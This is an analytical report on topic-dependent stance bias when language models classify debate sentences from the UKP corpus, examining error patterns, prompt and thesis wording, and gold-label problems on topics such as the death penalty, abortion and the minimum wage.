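# Topic-dependent stance bias when language models classify debate arguments: death penalty, abortion and minimum wage

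## Classifying arguments by stance, and how the topic can decide the answer

Stance classification is the task of deciding which side a text takes in a debate. A classifier takes a sentence and a topic and assigns one of three labels: for, against or no argument. Researchers used to train special-purpose programs for this task. Many now give a written instruction, or prompt, to a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

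Language models sometimes assign a stance to a sentence that human annotators labelled "no argument". Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) report an example in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*. The sentence says that the defects which the US Supreme Court conceded in death-penalty laws in the early 1970s "have not been appreciably altered" by the move to "guided discretion", meaning laws that guide juries in choosing between prison and death. Annotators labelled it "no argument", but language models labelled it "against". The researchers found that errors of this kind leaned towards "against" on the death penalty and abortion, and towards "for" on the minimum wage and marijuana legalisation. They suspect that the models rely on what people usually say about a topic rather than on the sentence itself.

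Here, topic-dependent stance bias means a systematic shift in a model's labels towards one side that varies with the topic and that the text does not support. The bias would come from a topic prior, which is the stance a model would predict from the topic alone.

A single wrong label does not meet the definition, because the shift must be systematic. A model that answers "against" too often on every topic has a different fault. The last part of the definition is the hardest to apply, because a classifier has to use the topic. The claim that guns make shootings worse is an argument for stricter gun laws and against wider gun ownership, so its label depends on the question. A classifier can also legitimately use background knowledge. In an earlier version of the study, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) discuss a sentence that only gives the cost of decommissioning a nuclear plant. Annotators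 labelled it against nuclear energy, since high costs are a familiar objection, but GPT-4 and Llama sometimes answered that it was no argument. In that case the models gave too little weight to the debate around the sentence. They also report the opposite failure, in which Llama labelled "Every parent wants the best for their child" as an argument against abortion, though neither the annotators nor GPT-4 did. Nothing in the sentence concerns abortion, so the label must have come from something other than its wording.

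Other work makes such a shortcut plausible. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) tested models by giving them background text on the topic, from Wikipedia or a web search, alongside the text to be labelled. Accuracy tended to fall, and the labels often shifted to match the stance of the background text. Feger and Boland (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, examined smaller, purpose-trained models on 17 collections of labelled sentences. To varying degrees, these models relied on particular content words, and their performance dropped markedly on unseen collections. Both results show that labels can depend on something other than the argument, though neither demonstrates a topic prior in a large model given only a sentence.

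### Who relies on the labels

The collection that contains the guided-discretion sentence was originally meant for argument search. In *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018) wanted to search large numbers of documents for reasons on either side of a controversial question, to help with decision making, legal reasoning and persuasive writing. A search tool with a topic-dependent stance bias would label neutral background as an argument for one side, so readers would see a more one-sided debate than the documents contain.

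Stance labels are now used well beyond search. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) lists applications in political discourse analysis, opinion monitoring, rumour and misinformation tracking, and social media moderation. It also distinguishes stance from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. For example, "The policy is harsh but necessary" has a negative tone but supports the policy.

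Social scientists count the labels and publish the totals, so errors in one direction distort their results more than errors that cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), human annotators had marked 67.5% of the tweets about abortion as against. Under a neutral prompt, the model Zephyr marked 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen each marked 43.9%. A researcher relying on any of the three models would have reported that a minority of these tweets were against abortion, when about two thirds were.

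That error is the reverse of the one Pietroń and colleagues found. Models mislabelled opposing tweets as neutral, but they mislabelled neutral web sentences about the same topic as opposing. The two studies used different models, texts and definitions of the neutral label, and any of these could account for the reversal. The direction of bias on abortion in one collection therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

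### The UKP corpus

Stab and colleagues built the UKP corpus, which is named after their laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They picked eight topics at random from online lists of controversial subjects: abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. For each topic, they searched Google for its name, dropped results that were not archived in the Wayback Machine, and kept the top 50. Software then removed menus and other boilerplate, split the text into sentences and discarded those without a verb or with fewer than three words, which left 27,520 sentences.

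Seven anonymous American crowd workers labelled each sentence through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They earned 1.2 cents each per sentence and took just under six seconds on average. A statistical tool combined their votes and removed about 2,000 sentences whose labels were too uncertain. Each of the remaining 25,492 has a gold label, the one treated as correct when scoring a model, and for more than half that label is "no argument".

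The workers judged each sentence without the surrounding text. Stab and colleagues chose this so that annotators would not have to read whole documents. They define an argument as "a span of text expressing evidence or reasoning" that someone could use to support or oppose the topic. An argument may presuppose common or specialist knowledge, but it must be clear which side it takes.

A statement of opinion without a reason does not count as an argument. One of the published examples calls for abolishing all federal wage standards and letting states and localities set their own. Its stance is clear, but it gives no reason, so its gold label is "no argument". Ordinary stance detection does not require a reason and would label it "against". A model that overlooks the requirement for a reason will label plain opinions as arguments. If most of the plain opinions on a topic are on one side, most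 of these errors will be on that side too, even without a topic prior.

The gold label on another published example is harder to defend. The argument cites a study in which minimum-wage workers were more likely to report poor health and to be unable to afford balanced meals, and it is labeled "against". A reader could just as well take it as a reason to raise the wage. A model that did so would be marked wrong, and its error would be in the same direction as the bias that Pietroń and colleagues report for the minimum wage.

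Pietroń and colleagues mistakenly describe the corpus as arguments from online comments. Stab and colleagues list news reports, editorials, blogs, debate forums and encyclopedia articles among their sources. Comments would consist mostly of people taking sides, whereas this mixture contains a good deal of explanation, history and legal background, which models tend to mistake for arguments. It also contains passages from longer pieces of advocacy, where a sentence's point may be lost out of context. Anyone who doubts a label can often check the original page. The data page, *UKP Sentential Argument Mining Corpus* (2020), offers the annotations without the sentences, but Stab and colleagues supply code that fetches the sentences from the Wayback Machine.

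*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the corpus among 33 datasets for testing language models on argumentation, and it tests models up to GPT-4.1. Its version of the stance task has only two answers, pro and con. It therefore leaves out sentences without an argument and cannot test for the kind of error that the guided-discretion sentence illustrates.

### Six kinds of error

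With three labels, there are six possible types of error. Pietroń and colleagues give each a two-letter code, with the gold label first and the model's label second. A means "against", F means "for", and N means "no argument". The examples below come from their study, and some are paraphrased.

| Code | Gold label | Model's label | Topic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NA | no argument | against | death penalty | the guided-discretion sentence |
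| NF | no argument | for | marijuana legalisation | Cocaine has a medical purpose, yet cartels control its production. |
| FA | for | against | abortion | Should we ban birth control too, since that would also kill a "human"? |
| FN | for | no argument | cloning | Genetic engineers have used DNA cloning to make more nutritious plants. |
| AF | against | for | abortion | "Some abortions happen because of societal pressures" |
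| AN | against | no argument | school uniforms | If students dislike uniforms, why force them to wear them? |

NA and FA errors add to the against side, and NF and AF errors add to the for side. FN and AN errors add to neither, but they shrink one side and so tilt the balance towards the other. This happened with the tweets about abortion, where many AN errors hid the opposition.

The AF example is an error towards "for" on a topic where Pietroń and colleagues found a lean towards "against". It also shows how much gold labels can depend on knowledge of a debate. The sentence about societal pressures contains no judgement of abortion. A reader has to infer that some women end pregnancies against their will and that this is a reason to object, as the annotators evidently did. A label that relies on how a debate usually goes is therefore biased only if nothing in the sentence prompts the inference.

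### Bias, misreading, wrong labels and stated opinions

Several other things can produce the same wrong label as a topic prior. The most ordinary is misreading, where the model misinterprets the sentence and would fail on a similar sentence about any subject. In 2025 Pietroń and colleagues gave an example. The thesis was that adding iron to the sea might increase production of nitrous oxide, a potent greenhouse gas. The argument was that the resulting algae blooms may release such gases. This supports the thesis, but DeepSeek R1 labelled it as against, probably because of the cautious "may" and the mention of harm. Few people hold a stock opinion on nitrous oxide from algae, so a topic prior is an unlikely cause.

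A wrong gold label can also make a sound answer look like bias, and the guided-discretion sentence is a poor example of bias. It appears word for word in *The Case Against the Death Penalty* (2012) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US advocacy organisation. Just before it, the ACLU dismisses changes in death sentencing as largely cosmetic, and just after it, the ACLU accuses the reforms of masking a random process. In context, the sentence argues against the death penalty. Even alone it is somewhat critical, since it alleges that known defects persist, and the definition of an argument allows reasons that presuppose some knowledge of the field.

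Pietroń and colleagues interpret the sentence as a description of procedure that the models misclassified as opposition. But the models may have correctly detected criticism that the crowd workers, at six seconds a sentence, missed. A model's label may also have been influenced by the ACLU's text if the passage was in its training data, or a strong prior against the death penalty may have produced the same label regardless of what the sentence meant. One label isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The sentence about parents wanting the best for their children is a much clearer case, because readers can see without any context that its words take no side.

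Other studies measure the stances that models express themselves, which is a different task from identifying the side another author has taken. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stated opinions with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a user's views with the positions of political parties. The models came out closer to left-leaning parties, especially the larger ones. *IssueBench* (2025) classifies the stance of texts that models write on political issues.

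A model could favour abolishing the death penalty and still recognise an argument for executions, as a competent human annotator can. *IssueBench* provides some evidence of this skill. It used Llama 3.1 70B to classify other models' answers, and Llama almost never mistook pro for con, although stance is far more explicit in those answers than in an isolated sentence from a web page.

The leans that Pietroń and colleagues report do not consistently match left-leaning opinions either. Opposition to the death penalty and support for the minimum wage would fit, but a lean towards "against" on abortion would not, if the models' views on abortion match the rest of their politics. Models' stated opinions also depend on how they are asked. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models placed themselves at the political centre, but their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian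 left. A political questionnaire score does not measure bias in labelling, and the study examines the effect of political framing on classification separately, with tests on hate speech and sentiment.

### The 2026 study and its models

Pietroń and colleagues tested ten models. Six are from Meta's Llama family, the smallest with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and several with about 70 billion or more. One is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further using its reasoning model R1. The other three are from OpenAI: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and GPT-5.2, which is available only as a paid service.

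Every model answered four versions of the question, two requiring the label in words and two requiring a single letter. Each pair had a short version and a longer one. For the large models, the team randomly drew 2,000 sentences per topic, 16,000 in all, keeping the three labels in the same proportions as in the full corpus.

GPT-5.2 agreed with the gold label on 78.0% of the UKP sentences, averaged over prompts and topics. The far smaller gpt-oss-120b scored 77.2%. The Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored between 71% and 73%, and the smallest Llama scored 37.3%. The study compares these figures with random guessing, which would score 33.3%. Always answering "no argument" is a harder baseline to beat, since it would be right on about 56% of the same sentences, more often than either of the two smallest models.

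GPT-5.2 reached 91.9% on a second collection, Args.me, whose arguments come from debate portals, each with an explicit thesis, and are labelled only "for" or "against". Some of the gap between the two scores must come from the difference in material. But the missing third label surely matters too, since the most frequent error on the UKP corpus was to find an argument where the annotators had found none. Telling "for" from "against" is easier than deciding whether a sentence takes a side at all, and a topic prior can affect that second decision most.

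Pietroń and colleagues compared errors across topics for only three of the ten models: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and the DeepSeek version of Llama. They chose these three for their strong results on the UKP corpus, so the reported leans describe capable models. Each lean is based on the three models' combined errors.

The two versions of the study cannot show whether better models lean less. The 2025 version, which used 200 sentences per topic, put GPT-4o at 81.7% on the UKP corpus, above the later GPT-5.2. However, five of the six models tested in both versions scored lower in 2026, and the three with 70 billion parameters lost 2.2 to 3.5 points each. The change of sample and set-up therefore probably explains most of the apparent decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. The 2025 version also reported a strong lean against the death penalty in Llama 3.3 70B, which makes the pattern on that topic less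 likely to be the result of one particular sample.

All ten models are now old by the field's standards. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and has had several successors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the topic-by-topic analysis on newer models. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test on VAST, an English stance collection with many different targets. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 labelled 78.5% of the 3,006 test items correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 74.8% correctly.

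These scores are similar to those on the UKP corpus, but that may be a coincidence, since the texts and the definition of the neutral label are different. The scores do indicate that newer models still make many errors on this kind of task. Overall accuracy cannot show whether those errors lean toward "for" or "against" depending on the topic, because too many "against" labels on the death penalty and too many "for" labels on the minimum wage can offset each other in the totals.

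## Wording the thesis and the labels

An audit for topic-dependent stance bias has to first establish which proposition "for" refers to on each topic. If the annotators and the model used different propositions, they can label a sentence differently even when both read it correctly. Because each topic has its own thesis, these disagreements can lean towards "for" on one topic and "against" on another, just as errors from a topic prior would.

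### Phrases and positions

Yuan, Xi and Singh (2025), in *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media*, distinguish stance towards a phrase, such as "nuclear weapon", from stance towards a position, such as "All countries should give up their nuclear weapons". The argument that such weapons deter attackers favours nuclear weapons but opposes the position. They credit the distinction to Allaway and McKeown's *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020).

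Yuan and colleagues class the UKP corpus as a phrase collection. Stab and colleagues chose topics that a keyword could express, and their crowd workers saw brief instructions, the topic and a list of sentences. This works if everyone agrees on what it means to be "for" the keyword. They probably do for the death penalty, because the dispute is mostly over whether to have it. But a supporter of the minimum wage may want to keep it, raise it or extend it to more workers, and a supporter of abortion may or may not accept a time limit.

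In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, workers first listed the topics they saw in a comment. They then gave a stance on a software-generated topic, which they could correct if it made no sense. The UKP workers could only pick one of the three labels, so a worker who saw two meanings in "minimum wage" had no way to record that.

Yuan and colleagues consider it easy to turn a phrase into a position, such as "Abortion" into "Abortion should be legalized". This is true for a new collection, where annotators can label arguments against the new sentence, but the choice of sentence matters more when the labels already exist. An argument for legal abortion up to twelve weeks supports legalisation but conflicts with "Abortion should be fully accessible", the position that Pietroń and colleagues used.

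Models may also classify stance less accurately when the target is a full claim than when it is a noun phrase. Li and colleagues tested five models on Chinese conversations with both kinds of target. They used macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-5.6 scored 78.0% on phrases and 70.7% on claims, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.2% and 70.1%, and the other three also did worse on claims. The researchers suspect that negations and qualifying conditions in the claims lowered the scores. However, the phrases and claims had different test items, so the claim items may simply have been harder.

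### The study's theses and prompts

Pietroń and colleagues wrote a short and a long thesis for every topic. The short thesis is close to the corpus keyword, and they had to reconstruct the long one.

| Short thesis | Long thesis | What the long thesis adds |
|---|---|---|
| death penalty | "The death penalty should be allowed." | very little |
| abortion | "Abortion should be fully accessible." | a demand that goes beyond legality |
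| minimum wage | "The minimum wage is justified and should be increased." | a second claim, about the level of the wage |

Only one of the four prompts, P2, used the long thesis. The table paraphrases the prompts and gives GPT-5.2's percentage accuracy with each.

| Prompt | Question | Answer format | Death penalty | Abortion | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Is the sentence an argument for or against the short thesis, or no argument? | words | 78.6 | 79.0 | 82.8 |
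| P2 | Is "the argument" for the long thesis, against it, or neutral? | one letter | 71.4 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| P3 | In the ongoing public debate, does the text support or oppose the short thesis, or is it not an argument? | words | 78.8 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| P4 | The same as P1 | one letter | 76.5 | 77.6 | 81.1 |

P2 did worst on all three topics. Across the corpus it also produced markedly more NF errors ("no argument" read as "for") than the other prompts. Pietroń and colleagues suggest that the long theses may have been narrower than the debates the labels were based on, and they conclude that a rough thesis gives higher accuracy on this corpus.

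On Args.me, where every argument comes with its own thesis, the equivalent of P2 did well. On arguments from the portal Debatewise, GPT-5.2 scored 89.3% with it and 85.9% with the equivalent of P4. So a full-sentence thesis does not lower scores by itself, at least when there are only two labels. The problem on the UKP corpus probably comes from pairing a new thesis with old labels.

P2 differs from the other prompts in its wording and labels as well as its thesis. It calls the sentence "the argument" before the model has classified it, and it replaces "no argument" with "neutral". P4 is the fairest comparison because it also requires a single letter. GPT-5.2 scored an average of 5.0 percentage points lower with P2 than with P4 over the eight topics. The largest drops were on abortion (7.0) and the minimum wage (6.9), where the long thesis goes well beyond the keyword. The smallest was on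 cloning (2.7), where the thesis is "Cloning should be allowed".

Those losses are consistent with an effect of the thesis, but results for the other two models in the error analysis only partly support one. Both models lost the most on abortion, and neither lost unusually much on the minimum wage. GPT-5.2 also lost 5.1 points on the death penalty, where the long thesis hardly changes the question, so some of the losses probably come from the words "the argument" and "neutral".

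On the minimum wage, the drop in performance was concentrated in sentences without an argument. The study reports accuracy and average recall, where recall is the share of sentences with a given gold label that the model labels correctly. Because "for" and "against" are almost equally common on this topic, the recall for "no argument" can be estimated from these two figures. For GPT-5.2, it was about 76% with P4 and about 62% with P2. A prompt that calls every sentence an argument could easily cause this drop, but it would not obviously favour "for" over "against". The long theses are therefore a likelier reason why P2 stood out for NF errors in particular.

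Models also score higher on average when they answer in words rather than single letters. P1 and P4 isolate this effect because they ask the same question. GPT-5.2 gained between 1.4 and 2.1 points on the three topics by answering in words. On gun control, Llama 3.1 70B scored 69.0% with words and 54.9% with letters, while gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with letters on the minimum wage. The size of the effect varies so much between models that an auditor should check it on the model in use.

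P3's reference to the "ongoing public debate" is a poor choice for an audit. A model that follows it will draw on what people usually say about the topic, and an audit is meant to test whether the model does that unprompted. The phrase made little difference to GPT-5.2's accuracy, and Pietroń and colleagues found that P3 had the most balanced mix of errors.

Some of that balance may be accidental. With P3, gpt-oss-120b scored 59.2% on nuclear energy, exactly the share of those sentences that have no argument, and its average recall was close to one third. It must have answered "no argument" to nearly everything, and it did much the same on school uniforms. Such runs produce AN and FN errors and hardly any NA or NF errors, so if the comparison of prompts included them, they would have offset the usual tendency to find too many arguments.

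### How "should be increased" can create a lean

One of the examples from Stab and colleagues, the sentence about the poor health of minimum-wage workers, has the gold label "against". A template from *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (2019) may help explain that label. Annotators in that project had to be able to fit each argument into the sentence "[topic] should be supported/opposed, because [argument]". "The minimum wage should be opposed, because the people who earn it are in poor health" is a weak argument, but it makes more sense than the same sentence with "supported". However, "The minimum wage should be increased, because the people who earn it are in poor health" is a familiar and reasonable argument, so the example would support a thesis that the wage should be increased.

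A model that answers "for" to the long thesis has therefore understood both the sentence and the question, but the scorer records an AF error. The study's minimum-wage sample has 446 sentences with the gold label "against". If one in ten of them criticised the wage for being too low, a model that applied the long thesis perfectly would make about 45 AF errors on them. GPT-5.2 made about 515 errors on this topic with P2, so 45 would be almost 9% of those. The real share of such sentences is unknown. Sentences that defend the present wage but oppose a rise would cause errors in the other direction, so the net lean would depend on which kind is more common.

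The lean that Pietroń and colleagues report on the minimum wage comes mainly from NF errors. The health example cannot explain these because its gold label is "against", but the same mismatch could produce NF errors too. For example, "A full-time worker on $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year" is information when read as a statement about the minimum wage, but it is close to being a reason when read as a response to the claim that the wage should be increased.

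Only P2 includes the words "should be increased". With the other prompts, a model might still take "for the minimum wage" to mean "for a higher one", since much of the American debate is about the level. The study reports errors by prompt and by topic, but not by prompt within each topic, so its figures don't show whether the lean is stronger with the long thesis. An auditor can test whether the wording is responsible for the lean by running both versions on the same sentences and checking whether the lean disappears with the short thesis.

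### Opinions without reasons

The other minimum-wage example from Stab and colleagues, the call to abolish federal wage standards, has the gold label "no argument" because it gives no reason. A model that labels it "against" identifies the stance correctly but misapplies the definition of an argument, which requires a reason. The scorer records this as an NA error, the same code it uses when a model labels a purely neutral sentence "against".

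This mismatch with the corpus is hard to blame on the model, because none of the four prompts explains that an argument must include a reason, and in everyday English people often call a firmly stated opinion an argument. P2 makes the expected answer even less likely. Its third option is "neutral", which the sentence plainly isn't, so "against" correctly answers the question in P2 even though it doesn't match the corpus label.

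Li and colleagues gave their models a written description of each label. "Against" covered opposition or criticism, and "neutral" covered informational, unrelated or ambiguous text, and text with no discernible stance. A model that followed these descriptions would also label the wage-standards sentence "against". For the UKP corpus, the description of "no argument" has to explicitly mention opinions given without reasons.

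The template from *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* does not by itself exclude opinions that give no reason. "The minimum wage should be opposed, because we should abolish all federal wage standards" is grammatical, as the project's guidelines required, but its second half only restates the first. It is safer to ask separately which side a sentence takes and whether it gives a reason. An auditor can then count plain opinions separately from neutral sentences that the model assigned to a side.

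### Which side is "for" on guns

The meaning of "for" can easily change even within one study, as the gun topic shows. The corpus topic is "gun control", and Pietroń and colleagues use the short thesis "stricter gun laws" and the long thesis "Gun access should be limited", so "for" should always mean for restrictions. An FA error should then be an argument for restrictions that a model read as opposing them. But in their discussion of errors by topic, the researchers reverse this meaning and describe FA errors on guns as "pro-access" statements that models read as opposing.

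Their examples do not settle the matter. One sentence says that drawing a gun and firing back during a mass shooting makes things worse. Its code is FA, which fits the thesis because the sentence is a reason to restrict guns. Another strongly supports the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms, but adds that something has to be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The researchers say its main conclusion supports regulation, yet its code is AN, so its gold label is "against". Either the annotators gave more weight to the first half of the sentence or the code is wrong.

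The data themselves are not reversed. The study lists 787 sentences for and 665 against on this topic, the same as the corpus paper's counts for and against gun control. GPT-5.2 scored 75.9% with P1. If the thesis had been worded in the opposite direction from the gold labels, a model that read every sentence correctly would have scored about 57%, because it would have been right only on the sentences without an argument.

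The mistake is therefore most likely in the written description. The study reports many FA and NA errors on guns, which under the stated thesis are errors towards opposing gun control. Anyone who cites this result using the "pro-access" description would wrongly conclude the opposite, that the models lean against gun access.

### A checklist for the thesis

- Find out what the annotators saw. If it was only a keyword, use the keyword as one version of the thesis, and do not treat the old labels as correct for a narrower version until someone has checked a sample.
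- Put one claim in each thesis. "Is justified and should be increased" is two.
- Write down what "against" would mean in practice, such as abolishing the minimum wage, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.
- For each topic, record one sentence that is clearly for the thesis and one that is clearly against it, and check every error code and example against them. Reversing the thesis is a further test.
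- Define "argument" in the prompt, including where opinions without reasons belong. Call the text "the sentence", and name the third label "no argument" unless the annotators used "neutral".
- Leave out references to public debate, and have the model answer in words.
- Keep everything except the thesis identical across topics, and report each prompt's errors separately before combining answers by vote.

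## Error patterns on death penalty, abortion, minimum wage and other topics

The main evidence for a topic-dependent lean is one table, where Pietroń and colleagues give the most common error on each topic and its share of that topic's errors. They pool the errors of GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DS70B, their name for the Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. On every topic, the most common error is finding an argument where the annotators found none. The last column below explains what each code means for the topic's thesis.

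| Topic | Most common error | Share of the topic's errors | How the models label neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | NA | 43.2% | as opposing the death penalty |
| Marijuana legalisation | NF | 33.0% | as supporting legalisation |
| Abortion | NA | 32.3% | as opposing abortion |
| Gun control | NA | 32.3% | as opposing stricter gun laws |
| Cloning | NA | 31.2% | as opposing cloning |
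| Minimum wage | NF | 30.3% | as supporting the minimum wage |
| School uniforms | NA | 29.4% | as opposing uniforms |
| Nuclear energy | NA | 28.8% | as opposing nuclear energy |

Only two of the eight rows include an example. The death penalty example is the guided-discretion sentence, which may well be a criticism and not a neutral description. The marijuana example is the sentence about cocaine's medical purpose and the cartels, which gpt-oss-120b labelled as an argument for legalisation. The sentence doesn't mention marijuana, and a debater could use it to argue either that prohibition leaves a useful drug under criminals' control or that criminals keep control of a drug even when it has a legal medical use. Nothing in the wording favours the first reading, so this is the better example of a label that comes from the topic.

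The study gives no example of the dominant error for the other six topics. Its sentences on abortion, guns, cloning and school uniforms illustrate other codes, and it includes no sentences on nuclear energy or the minimum wage. Readers therefore can't judge whether the "neutral" sentences on the minimum wage really were neutral.

### What the percentages leave out

These are shares of errors, and most labels were correct. The study does not state whether the table counts all four prompts. If it does, about 23% of the three models' labels on the death penalty were wrong, and NA errors made up about 10% of all labels on that topic. NA errors made up about 8% of labels on abortion, and NF errors about 6% on the minimum wage. A lean of this size would matter to someone counting labels but would be hard to notice when reading a few dozen of them.

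A more serious gap is that the table omits the second most common error. On abortion, NF could account for anywhere from almost none to almost 32% of the errors, so the table doesn't show whether the models mislabel neutral sentences much more often as "against" or about equally as "for" and "against". This matters most for marijuana and the minimum wage, where the claim of a lean towards "for" depends entirely on NF being the most common error.

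A narrow lead would also be weak evidence, even with thousands of errors per topic, because the errors are not all independent. If three models each answer four prompts, a single ambiguous sentence that they all wrongly label "against" can produce twelve errors. An auditor should count distinct sentences as well as errors, and calculate any margin of error from the sentences.

### Abortion and the general tilt towards "against"

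NA is the most common error on six of the eight topics. When the models mistake a non-argument for an argument, they usually label it as an argument against. A bias specific to abortion should make its NA share higher than usual, but the share is not unusually high. It is the same as for gun control and about one point higher than for cloning, yet Pietroń and colleagues list abortion, and not the other two, as a topic with a bias. The abortion figure could reflect a general tilt towards "against".

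The death penalty has an NA share almost 11 points above that of any other topic, though a technical fault may have widened the gap. In two runs, on nuclear energy and school uniforms, gpt-oss-120b answered "no argument" to almost everything. These runs added some 2,700 missed arguments to the error counts and hardly any NA errors, which would lower the NA share on those two topics, which are at the bottom of the table.

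The researchers appear to have kept the faulty runs, since the study's average accuracy for gpt-oss-120b is 77.2% and would be nearly 79% without them. If the error table also includes these runs, leaving them out would raise the NA share to about 38% on school uniforms and 36% on nuclear energy. Their inclusion would also explain why school uniforms rank second to last among the NA topics in the table, even though the researchers, describing a separate chart, name school uniforms and the death penalty as the topics most prone to NA errors.

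With this correction, the death penalty would still rank first, but by about five points. Abortion would drop from joint second to joint fourth among the six NA topics, which would make the evidence for a particular bias on abortion even weaker.

The results for cloning also seem inconsistent. Its most common error is NA, but the chart's description lists it, with marijuana, as most prone to NF. These can both be true if cloning has many errors of each kind. For cloning to have more NF errors than the minimum wage, where NF is the most common error, NF would have to make up at least 27% of the errors on cloning, but less than the 31.2% for NA. So if the chart and the table cover the same models, the models misclassified neutral sentences about cloning as for and against in nearly equal numbers, and the most common error alone is misleading.

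### Marijuana and the minimum wage

Marijuana and the minimum wage stand out because NA does not come first on them. It would if the models had only a general tilt towards "against", so something about the topics, their sentences or their theses must have counteracted that tilt.

The long thesis may partly explain the pattern on the minimum wage, because it adds that the wage "should be increased" and so turns some background information into a reason. This objection applies less to marijuana, because the short thesis, "legalisation of marijuana", and the long one, "Marijuana should be legal", are so similar that all four prompts use nearly the same proposition. P2 produced more NF errors than the other prompts across the corpus, but that would have raised the NF share on every topic. The evidence of a lean towards "for" is therefore stronger on marijuana than on the minimum wage, although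 the size of the lean depends on the missing figure for NA.

The NA errors on gun control, like those on abortion, do not fit a left-leaning bias, so a single political bias in the models could not explain all the results in the table.

### Differences between the models

Pooled results also hide large differences between models. Pietroń and colleagues report that the errors of GPT-5.2 and DS70B lean most strongly towards finding arguments in neutral sentences, while gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b have a more even mix of errors.

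The models differ in their detailed results. The table shows each model's estimated recall on the minimum wage with P4, calculated from its accuracy and average recall.

| Model | Arguments labelled correctly | Neutral sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 86% |
| DS70B | 75% | 78% |

GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b have nearly the same overall accuracy, at 81.1% and 81.5%, but they make different errors. GPT-5.2 finds too many arguments and would present more background as argument in a search tool, while gpt-oss-120b misses too many and would leave more real arguments out.

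Many of the arguments that gpt-oss-120b missed consist of facts or statistics. The study attributes 2,030 errors to models treating such sentences as information rather than arguments, and gpt-oss-120b made about 1,222 of them. One example is a finding by researchers at Arizona State University that students without uniforms reported higher self-perception scores. The annotators counted this as an argument against uniforms, but gpt-oss-120b labelled it "no argument". GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake.

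DS70B falls between the other two and has more trouble with emotional language and with context from outside the sentence. In the study's example, it labelled the sentence about DNA cloning and more nutritious plants "no argument" because the sentence did not address the wider ethical or social implications of cloning humans or animals. The model apparently didn't count the reason as an argument because it isn't part of the usual debate about cloning. Learned associations with a topic can thus cause FN and AN errors as well as the NA and NF errors in the table.

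The models also differ on the death penalty. NA accounts for about 27% of gpt-oss-120b's errors on this topic, calculated from that model's separate figures. For the pooled share to reach 43.2%, NA must account for at least half of the combined errors of GPT-5.2 and DS70B. The pooled share is therefore too low for those two models combined and too high for gpt-oss-120b.

The samples also differed in size, because gpt-oss-120b labelled all the sentences on each topic while the other two models labelled 2,000. If the researchers pooled every error, gpt-oss-120b contributed about 47% of the errors on abortion but 36% on the minimum wage, so some of the difference between topics could come from the mix of models. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving every model the same sentences and reporting each model's errors separately.

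### Tweets about abortion

*Two Wrongs, No Right* found the opposite error when three models, each with 7 billion parameters, labelled 280 tweets about abortion. The error appeared under four different prompts. One gave only the task, one stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a "deterministic text-classification function", and one let the model reason briefly before answering. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each model labelled "against", compared with 67.5% for the human annotators.

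| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

All twelve results are below the human figure, the closest by 13.6 points. They fall short mainly because the models labeled too many tweets neutral, which the audit calls neutrality bias. No prompt helped all three models. Reasoning before labeling brought Mistral 10 points closer to the human figure but moved Qwen slightly further away.

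The mix of labels explains part of the contrast with the UKP corpus. About 62% of the UKP sentences on abortion have no argument, so models have many chances to mistake a neutral sentence for opposition. Only 45 of the 280 tweets were neutral, while 189 were against, so most chances were for the opposite mistake. But under the task-only prompt, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr were also poor at recognising opposition to abortion, even though it was common. Mistral and Qwen must each have missed at least 66 of the 189 opposing tweets, and Zephyr at least 111.

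The age and size of the models probably matter too. Pietroń and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size to the models in the audit, on the UKP sentences about abortion. With P1, its accuracy and average recall imply that it labelled about 80% of the neutral sentences correctly but only about 40% of the arguments. By the same estimate, GPT-5.2 labelled 75% of the neutral sentences and 85% of the arguments correctly. So with the same sentences and prompt, the small model's errors were mostly missed arguments, while GPT-5.2 mostly mislabelled neutral sentences as arguments. With P2, however, the small model did better on arguments than on neutral sentences, so its tendency to miss arguments also depended on the prompt.

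In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested five models on political tweets and posts from a debating website. Llama 3 8B, another small model, also gave many neutral answers, even though the prompt allowed only "favor" or "against". The posts and tweets covered several subjects, including gay rights and US politicians, so the drift to neutral is probably a general tendency of some smaller models rather than a response to abortion in particular.

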